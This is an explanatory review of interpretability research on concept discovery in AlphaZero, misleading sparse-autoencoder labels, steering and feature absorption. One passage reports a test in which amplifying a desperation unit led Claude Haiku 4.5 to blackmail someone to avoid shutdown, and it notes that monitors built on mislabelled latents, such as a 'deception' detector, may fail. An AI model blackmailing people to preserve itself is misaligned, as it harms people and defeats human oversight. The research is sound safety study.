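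All seven concepts came from people. Hewitt and colleagues also tried a category with no ordinary name, namely answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. With a token for this category, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had five examples in the prompt instead. So a single vector can represent a category that nobody has a word for. The researchers still defined this category themselves, and finding one that a model developed without them is harder.

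### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because programs play it better than people do and centuries of games record what people know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts in AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaZero is not a language model. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a tree search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations.

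*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations. Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players don't. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations and looked for directions that could explain a plan, meaning a sequence of moves with a reason behind it.

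They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the system had learned late in training. For each one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines its search had explored. They then looked for a vector with as few non-zero numbers as possible whose dot product with the activations was higher at every step of the chosen line than in the worse lines.

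For example, suppose each activation has three numbers. Over two steps, the preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and (3, 4, 1), and a worse line gives (1, 5, 2) and (2, 5, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) picks out the first number, which is 2 and then 3 for the preferred line, and 1 and then 2 for the worse one. The vector meets the condition because the preferred line has more of whatever that number represents at each step. Plans can also work by avoiding something, in which case the condition is reversed.

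This search produces many vectors, including some for familiar ideas and some that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them:

- **Teachability.** They collected other positions that fit the vector and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had chosen the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They then tested it on positions it had not seen. A useful concept should improve its play there more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games does. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
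- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, using directions from its own games and then directions from human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1%.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, then, about 24 would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter. The novelty filter only compares games, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could pass as new.

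### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first tried the puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

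| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, White would be lost. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination was new enough to surprise a world champion. The grandmaster's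 score on the puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

Schut and colleagues found it hard to put the concept into words. Their description includes exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, but they admit that it may not capture the idea fully. Even so, the grandmaster improved after seeing examples.

The evidence is thin, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge in calling the study a proof of concept. Only four grandmasters took part, each studied different concepts, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the grandmasters to look for strange, quiet moves in general. Schut and colleagues think players at this level are less susceptible to that, since they already look for such moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have tested this possibility.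 The study made a comparison of this kind for an earlier version of AlphaZero but not for the grandmasters.

The reported standard error also looks too small. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but if each concept counts as one observation, the published gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

Other chess models may also represent positions in less human terms in their later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess model that plays at grandmaster level and, like most language models, is a transformer. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien. But the deeper layers may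 still contain these concepts in another form, and people may be able to learn representations they don't recognise now.

### Alien concepts and the case for new words

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "alien" in a stricter sense, for concepts that affect a machine's behaviour but are "effectively untranslatable" into human concepts. A machine may also have many concepts that people don't yet have but could learn with effort or a good explanation. If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's ideas, those ideas were new to them but not alien.

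Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They develop this into the principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, or most of it in the weaker form. People may need plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The principle is inspired by computer science, where any general-purpose computer can, in principle, simulate any other. Minds that can explain things may be universal in a similar way.

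Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak form to hold, because the research cannot achieve its aim if people cannot understand most of what matters in a model. They do not argue that the principle is true.

The chess study gives this view some support but doesn't show how common alien concepts are. Schut and colleagues discarded almost all their candidates before any person saw them. Many were probably useless or familiar, but we can't tell whether some were important and beyond human understanding. The grandmasters failed to improve on some of the concepts they were shown, but that doesn't settle the question either, because four puzzles and limited study gave them little chance to learn.

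Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for machine concepts, and that machines need new words for some human ones. A useful word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. It can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". They expect the need for new words to grow as machines outperform people in more areas, and doubt that larger models will converge on human concepts.

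One objection to coining new words is that people can always describe a new idea with a longer combination of old ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome, as it would be to define a house every time you mentioned one. Because they accept this possibility, their position is compatible with explanatory optimism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether people can understand a machine's concepts at all, while the case for new words is mostly about whether people can discuss those concepts efficiently. The two positions would conflict only if some concept had no human description of any length.

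New words could also keep researchers from assuming that a model's concept matches the human one. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the neuron's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The same caution applies to any tool that translates activations into English, because the words it produces already have meanings.

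In a small experiment, they trained a token on the answers that a Gemma model rated highest, with its lowest-rated answers as the rejected ones. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 to answers requested as extremely "good" in this sense and 3.2 to answers requested as the opposite, which is a small difference. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest, so training the token showed something about Gemma's standard that using the English word "good" would not have shown.

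Someone still has to find out what a new word covers. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and say that a new word works best for ideas just beyond what its users already know. Schut and colleagues chose world champions for a similar reason, and taught them with examples instead of words.

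## Labels that fit the strongest examples and little else

A latent's label usually summarises the passages that activate it most strongly, so it can fit those passages but not most of the others that activate it. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt looked for such failures in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with one for each of the model's 32 layers and 32,768 latents in each. They took the labels, which OpenAI's o4-mini had written, from Neuronpedia.

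### Coffee latents and coffins

More than 150 of the labels mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues picked latents with such labels, and some with labels on other subjects, and wrote short texts to see which words activated them. They also steered the model with these latents, using a coefficient to set the strength. A negative coefficient subtracts the latent's direction.

One latent in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", mostly fits its label. It was active on "coffee", "espresso" and coffee words in German and Japanese, but not on rarer terms such as "ristretto" and "crema". When steered with this latent at a coefficient of 2, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

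A latent in layer 29 has the shorter label "references to coffee", which fits it badly. In a text about coffee shops and coffins, it was active on the letters "coff" in both. In a longer text about a barista, it was inactive on the coffee terms, including the word "coffee", which is a single token in this model. Ronge and colleagues then gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral, ending in "lowered the", and steered the latent with a coefficient of −20. The model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin". They conclude that the latent refers to a string of letters and not to coffee, and they count this against the claim that SAEs extract features akin to human concepts.

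The result is clearer evidence against the label than against the latent, since "words that contain 'coff'" is easy to understand. The steering evidence is also ambiguous. Each published result is a single continuation of about 70 tokens, and the study doesn't compare the effect with that of an equally large push in an unrelated direction, which might also have replaced "coffin" with its closest synonym. Adding the direction instead, with a coefficient of 20, led the model to continue the drinks prompt with fluent praise of coffee and no mention of coffins. One explanation for both results is that the latent makes words beginning with "coff" more likely, and the rest of the sentence determines which one the model writes.

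Two other latents, in layers 6 and 19, have exactly the same label. Steering with each of the three gave different continuations of "My favorite drink is":

| Coefficient | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, then "coffee drinks" | Margarita | Margarita |
| 5 | "Coffee" over and over | Coffee, fluent | Margarita |
| 10 | "Coffee" over and over | Coffee, fluent | Coffee, fluent |
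| 30 | Fragments | Fragments | Coffee, fluent |
| 50 | Fragments | Fragments | Fragments |

Part of this difference is probably due to scale. Activations grow larger in later layers, so the same coefficient changes them proportionally less. But a person who had only the labels couldn't tell these latents apart.

Labels within one layer did not distinguish latents much better. Layer 18 has five latents with coffee labels, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to suit each label. If the labels captured real differences, each list should have activated its own latent most strongly, after adjusting for how active each latent gets. Two of the five lists did. The test is slightly biased against the labels because some of the phrases, such as "Java as social glue", are unusual English.

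The failures extended beyond coffee. A latent with a label about hazards and influential experiences was also active on "exposure" in a sentence about photography. One with a label about the word "Morocco" was active on parts of "morsel" and "morals", and steering with it produced a paragraph full of the word "morning". Another, with a label about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" alone. In layer 15, a latent with a label about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens. Labels about sadness, lists and the phrase "would have" were much more accurate, both about what activated the latents and about what steering did.

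Steering sometimes gave unexpected results even when the label looked right. Steering with the only tennis latent in layer 16 changed the answer to "My favorite sport is" from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis at a coefficient of 2. The soccer answer may only show that a small push can switch the model between continuations that were about equally likely. Steering with a latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, which remained the example at higher strengths.

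Ronge and colleagues infer that nobody can tell from a label whether a latent will behave as described. They want safety research to focus less on what features represent and more on reliably predicting and controlling what models write, much as drug regulators require evidence about patients but not a full account of the chemistry. This wouldn't be easy either, since steering was about as unreliable as the labels in their own results. They picked their cases by hand, so we can't estimate from the study what share of labels fail. They argue that even a few easily found failures are cause for concern in safety-critical uses, and that seems right.

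### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers ran into this problem before SAEs existed in their present form. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most strongly activated single units in the last layer of BERT. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about what songs mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each group had a clear pattern, but a label based on that pattern did not fit the other two groups.

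Across four collections of sentences, the units examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Directions chosen at random looked just as meaningful. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for units, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. So a striking pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a direction has any special role in the model. Geometry partly explains these patterns. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, where sentences that are close together tend to be similar. The sentences farthest along any direction are often close together, so they look alike.

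A label can go wrong within a single collection too. Take an invented latent that is active on 1,000 of the 100,000 texts in a collection, of which 500 are about coffee:

| Strength of the latent | Texts | About coffee |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 | 20 | 20 |
| About 6 | 180 | 90 |
| About 2 | 800 | 90 |
| Not active | 99,000 | 300 |

The 20 texts that activate this latent most strongly are all about coffee, so someone who reads only those will label it "coffee". But they are only 2% of the texts that activate it. In a random sample of 20 active texts, about four would be about coffee.

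The label "coffee" may also pass a test in which a scoring model uses it to separate the 20 texts that activate the latent most strongly from 20 random texts on which the latent is inactive. All of the first 20 are about coffee, but only about one in 330 inactive texts is, so the label will nearly always give a perfect score.

Two measures reveal the problem. Precision is the share of the texts activating a latent that fit its label, and recall is the share of the texts fitting the label that activate the latent:

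precision = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

recall = 200 / 500 = 40%

The strongest examples give an estimate of precision for only an unusual 2% of the active texts. They give no information about recall, because they all activate the latent. (Some papers swap the two terms. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) treats the label as the detector, so it uses "recall" for the share of active texts that fit the label, which is precision here.) Precision also depends on the collection of texts, and the same latent could have a precision near 100% in a collection of café reviews.

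*Beyond Top Activations* instead recommends a single score, the correlation between the label and the latent's strength across all inputs. For the invented latent, this correlation would be about 0.37 if a judge correctly identified which texts are about coffee every time.

In this example, the label fits poorly even if strong activations count for more, because texts about coffee account for only about 31% of the latent's total activity. Giving strong activations more weight would make sense if weak activity were only interference between overlapping directions, which the model may largely ignore. Researchers can use ablation to test whether weak activity matters in a real model.

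Reading a latent's examples more carefully sometimes corrects its label. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, used the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied and looked at the latents active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick* about growing grim about the mouth. The automatic label for one latent mentions physical actions and states "involving force or effort", which does not describe a grim mouth well. Its top examples include "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared". Grindrod suggests that it responds to verbs that take a body part, which would explain why it is active on "growing" here. This correction still rests on the strongest examples, plus one sentence from elsewhere, so it could fail on weaker ones.

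### Texts that fit the label but do not activate the latent

Low recall is harder to notice than low precision, because the missed texts never appear among a latent's examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missed texts by having language models write new texts with the same properties as those that activate a latent. Many latents that seemed interpretable from their examples often failed to activate on the new texts. People confirmed that the missed texts resembled the originals. Across seven kinds of SAE, latents in wider SAEs missed more texts on average.

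Generated texts may still differ from the originals in some way that affects the model. Serbian allows a stricter test, because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The two versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each had a paraphrase, checked by native speakers, and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for 3,600 texts in total. Karne ran them through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE latents were active on the last token.

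Karne first tested whether texts with the same meaning activate the same latents, measuring the overlap between two texts as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on at least one. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. If each text activates 15 latents, the paraphrases share about eight and the unrelated sentences share three or four. The overlap between paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

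The overlap was higher for smaller changes, at 0.50 between Serbian and Russian, 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.73 between the two Serbian alphabets. Many latents therefore seem to track meaning across languages, so a label that describes a topic could be accurate.

Karne then tested individual latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, such as "political leaders", rather than spelling or language. The table shows how often such a latent was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

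| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the latents missed Serbian 30.1% of the time, averaged across its two alphabets, or about four times as often as they missed reworded English. This is the study's headline figure, but it comes from the deepest of the four layers, and in layer 16 the latents missed Serbian only 1.4 times as often. The comparison also favours English, because Karne chose latents that were active on English and Russian versions of the same sentences. Karne acknowledges this and treats the gap as an upper bound.

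The difference between the alphabets is more convincing, since neither Serbian version was used to choose the latents. In layer 53, the latents failed to activate on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin script, although the sentences were otherwise identical. In layer 40, a latent labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

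These figures may overstate how much the latents miss. Karne recorded activity only on the last token, so a latent that was active on the skier's name but inactive at the end of the sentence would count as a miss. The SAEs also set any activity below a learned threshold to zero, so a weaker response can look like no response.

Karne attributes the problem to the latents rather than their labels, because labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave almost the same ratio between the alphabets. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the labels only determined which latents entered the test, and Karne got nearly the same results after dropping the label requirement. But for the same reason, the experiment mainly measures latents, and it shows that many of them respond unevenly to the same content. In a check of some of the missed latents, the labels were largely accurate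 for the latents' strongest examples.

The label "political leaders" is misleading if it leads someone to expect the latent to respond equally well in every language. "Political leaders, mostly in English and Russian" might be a good description of the same latent. This matters to anyone who uses a latent labeled "deception" to detect deception, because it might work in English and fail in Serbian.

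Even when one latent fails to activate, the model may still represent the meaning, because a more general latent may be active instead, as Karne notes. The pattern fits how often each form appears on the web, where English makes up 40% to 45% of pages, Russian 6% to 7% and Serbian under 0.3%, but Karne did not test that explanation. The study also did not separate the language model from the SAE, and either could handle Cyrillic Serbian less well because it was trained on less of it.

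### When a latent is active and what it does

A label with perfect precision and recall would still only describe when a latent is active. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of research notes from Anthropic, give an example with two units for the colour green. The units come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to reproduce what the model's MLP layers compute. They had similar top examples, and both were active on the same word when the researchers asked a model the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

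The units differ in which later units they influence. The one that had no effect earlier mostly feeds into units for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. When the model was asked for the code for green with this unit suppressed, its answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). So the unit does represent green, but the model uses it mainly for colour codes.

Goel and colleagues found a more worrying version of this with several units related to desperation. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, which it normally refuses to do. Only one of the units led the model to blackmail when amplified. The units' later connections suggest that this one was about acting on desperation, while the others were about discussing it. A monitor built on the wrong unit could have had a very similar label.

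A single steering test may not be enough to check a label either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open chat model. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers that began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then steered the model at several strengths while asking it about its identity, and collected 96 answers at each strength.

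| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Subtracting the latent's direction reduced disclaimers, as the label would suggest, but adding it reduced them too. At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with contemplative text, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". The paper concludes that the label describes only one of the behaviours along this direction.

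Much of the change in Qwen could be the model breaking down, since only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact by measures of repetition and vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. A similar latent in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. At a coefficient of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, and the share of answers written as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. About 89% of these answers were intact.

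Neither result clearly makes the original label wrong. As Grindrod points out, noticeable steering usually pushes a feature beyond its normal level of activity, and a label is meant to describe how the feature behaves in ordinary text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also took their labels from answers in their own experiment, and acknowledge that examples from a broad collection might have revealed the second voice. They could not estimate how common such latents are. They screened 50 Qwen latents and found one candidate, which they rejected on inspection.

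They found another effect that no single label would predict. Three Qwen latents had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at a moderate strength left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three together, the model sometimes kept the form of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes, as in "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed the activations equally far in random directions. It happened in none of the 360 answers produced while suppressing five other sets of three latents. Seven answers is a small number, and on one side of a similar test in Llama, a single latent did about as much damage as three when the pushes were equally large.

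### Looking beyond the strongest examples

Goel and colleagues measured how much later connections help as an alternative source of evidence. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking units. Only one unit in each group changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the units by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means the right unit always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the strongest examples, the score was 0.457, barely better than guessing. It improved to 0.381 with the later connections, and to 0.355 with the words each unit directly promotes as well. The gain is modest and the test was small, and they present the result as preliminary.

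A latent's weights are another source, and they require no example texts at all. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a latent with the two lists of vectors that the model uses for tokens, one for reading them in and one for predicting them. In the notation of the first section:

how strongly token t tends to activate latent i ≈ eᵢ · (input vector of t)

how strongly latent i promotes token t ≈ dᵢ · (output vector of t)

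For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the tokens with the highest output scores include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng counted the latents whose top tokens were this clearly related. Using output scores, they found that such latents made up about a quarter of the total on average in two Gemma models. That share depends on the cutoff they chose, so its change with depth is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model from the coffee study, latents that met the cutoff by output scores were almost absent from the early layers but made up more than half of the last one. Those that met it by input scores were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third. This fits the idea that the "coff" latent, in layer 29 of 32, mainly promotes certain next words, an effect that a label based only on the text that activates the latent would describe poorly.

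Liu and Deng checked the output scores with ablation, switching off latents one at a time and measuring the change in the model's score for each latent's top token. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, the change was larger than for a comparison latent of similar size that was active at the same point. They also found latents that influence which other tokens the next layer draws information from. The typical effect of switching off one of these was at least nine times as large as that of switching off its comparison latent. A latent can have this kind of role without a topic that shows up in its examples, much like the loop counter that Smith imagined. The weights can therefore help identify some roles that examples miss, but the ablations don't show that labels based on weights are better overall.

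*FADE* (2025) found that labels also improve when the labelling model is given more examples, though at a higher cost. It also suggests that the problem could get worse in larger SAEs because they divide concepts more finely. Text matching a slightly wrong description might still activate the intended latent in a small SAE, but may fail to do so in a large one.

The choice of examples matters as well as their number. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of the active examples when ranked by strength. For the invented coffee latent, at least 15 of those 20 extra texts would come from the weakest band, where only about one in nine is about coffee, so the labelling model would have a good chance of noticing that most are about something else. The test also includes texts where the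 latent is inactive but another with a similar direction is active, so a label has to do more than distinguish coffee from random text.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) instead trains a model to write labels, using the latents' activity as feedback. Neuronpedia labeled one latent as being about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the latent at all. The trained model identified the subject as Dart, a programming language, and texts written to fit the new label activated the latent strongly. Another latent had a label about third-person singular verbs, but the word "Hates" in film titles activated it. These are two selected cases, and a label that is too narrow can pass this test, because texts written to fit it cover only part of what activates the latent.

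Karne suggests addressing the gaps between languages by drawing examples from several languages and flagging latents that respond inconsistently to versions of the same sentence, but has not tested either idea.

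## A first-letter feature with exceptions

When a latent doesn't activate on a text that fits its label, it's usually hard to tell whether the language model or the SAE is responsible, because nobody knows exactly which category the model uses. Spelling is easier to investigate because the right answer is known for every word, and researchers can ask the model for it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to test hundreds of SAEs and found latents that seem to mean "starts with S" but don't activate on particular words that start with S.

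### "Starts with S", except for "short"

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The SAEs tested had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then left the letter blank for a new word. Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes on 80% of the words to predict the new word's first letter from the activations at that word. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's direction, then compared the latent with the probe on the remaining words.

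No SAE matched the probes. The type of error depended on L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents had high precision but low recall, so they were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with a high L0, they had low precision and high recall.

In one SAE from layer 3, latent 6510 detects words that start with S fairly well. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, is 0.81. But the latent is inactive on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", is active instead.

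Latent 1085 also encodes the missing letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it is about five times as strong when active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect, so the model was relying on that part to spell the word. They call this pattern feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the direction of the general feature.

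### How often absorption happens

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classifies correctly even though all of the letter's main latents are inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction overlaps with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

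Every SAE tested had some absorption, including those the researchers trained on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, and it varied widely between letters. The researchers regard these rates as underestimates because the measure ignores words whose first letter is represented across several latents and words on which the main latent is weakened but still active. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so switching off latents at the word itself has little effect.

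*SAEBench* (2025), a public set of tests for SAEs, adapts the measure to include partial and shared absorption. It also replaces the ablation with a direct calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues used SAEBench and found an absorption rate of 0.49 for a common type of SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. This figure isn't directly comparable with the original rates because the measure changed, but it suggests that absorption can affect a large share of words.

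### Why training leaves exceptions

The sparsity penalty, which can favour a single latent for a pair of features, also explains these exceptions. Suppose a model has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". If both have size 1 and are at right angles, we can write their directions as (1, 0) and (0, 1). An ordinary S-word has the activation (1, 0). "Short" always has both features, so its activation is (1, 1), which has length √2.

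One possible SAE has a latent for each feature. Both latents are active at strength 1 on "short", so the penalty is 2λ. In another SAE, the second latent points along the sum of the two features. If the general latent is off, the second latent can reconstruct "short" by itself at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Giving the general latent encoder weights of (1, −1) turns it off on "short", where its weighted sum is 1 − 1 = 0, but keeps it on for an ordinary S-word, where the sum is 1.

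| SAE | Ordinary S-word, (1, 0) | "Short", (1, 1) | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | General latent at 1 | General latent at 1, "short" latent at 1 | 2λ |
| General latent with an exception | General latent at 1 | Combined latent at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both SAEs reconstruct every word perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, and the SAE with the exception has the lower loss for any positive λ. Training can also reach the exception gradually. When the second latent takes on half of the S direction, the penalty on "short" has already fallen to about 1.62λ.

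Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for a penalty that ignores the length of each latent's direction. That penalty falls from 2 to 1. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, derive the version with the square root. They also show that the problem arises in SAEs that limit how many latents can be active at once instead of using a penalty, because an exception frees a place for another latent.

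The argument depends on a hierarchy in which "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If "short" could occur alone, the combined latent would add an S that wasn't there. Chanin and colleagues tested this by training small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned a general latent with an exception when a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent fell to about two-thirds of its usual strength when both features were present.

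This also suggests why wider SAEs have more absorption. An exception occurs only when a specific latent takes over the general feature's direction, and a wider SAE has room for more latents that respond to single words. Absorption could therefore be one reason latents in wider SAEs missed more texts in Tian and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section.

### Feature splitting

A wider SAE may also lose a general latent altogether. In feature splitting, a small SAE has one latent for "math", while a larger one has separate latents for "algebra", "geometry" and so on instead. Absorption is harder to notice because the SAE still has a latent that looks general and works on most examples.

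Chanin and colleagues found splitting in a layer 0 SAE, where one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". They detected it by training a classifier on the best latent for the letter and then on the best two. Adding the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each.

They don't think this kind of splitting is much of a problem, since both latents are easy to find and the distinction may be useful. Bussmann and colleagues are more worried, because an SAE with latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general lacks a category that the model may use.

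In the arithmetic above, splitting occurs when the exceptions cover every case. If every text about maths is about algebra or geometry, and both have latents that include the maths direction, the general maths latent is not needed. In absorption, the exceptions cover only some cases. For example, a few common S-words may have their own latents, while a general latent covers the rest.

A strong enough penalty can also do the reverse and merge specific features into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026) also call this "absorption" in *HiPACE*, which can cause confusion. In their simplified model, each active latent adds a fixed penalty λ to the loss, and k related features, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together. Each differs from the shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. Using only the fruit latent gives a lower loss than using the k specific ones when λ is greater than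 α²k/(k − 1).

### A category that may exist only in the SAE

The evidence suggests that Gemma's category for words that start with S includes "short". Someone who treated the SAE's latents as a list of the model's categories would leave it out. The same probe direction identifies both "short" and other S-words, and the model relies on that direction to spell "short". In the artificial data, where the true features were known, none of them had exceptions, but the SAE introduced one.

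With absorption, the model may well have the ordinary human category, but the tool that researchers use to read the model has divided that category strangely. This differs from a mismatch that arises because the model has unusual categories of its own. AlphaZero's chess concepts, for example, surprised grandmasters because the system had learned something they hadn't. Renaming the latent "starts with S, except 'short'" would describe the latent more accurately, but it would give a less accurate picture of the model by implying that the model's own category has that exception.

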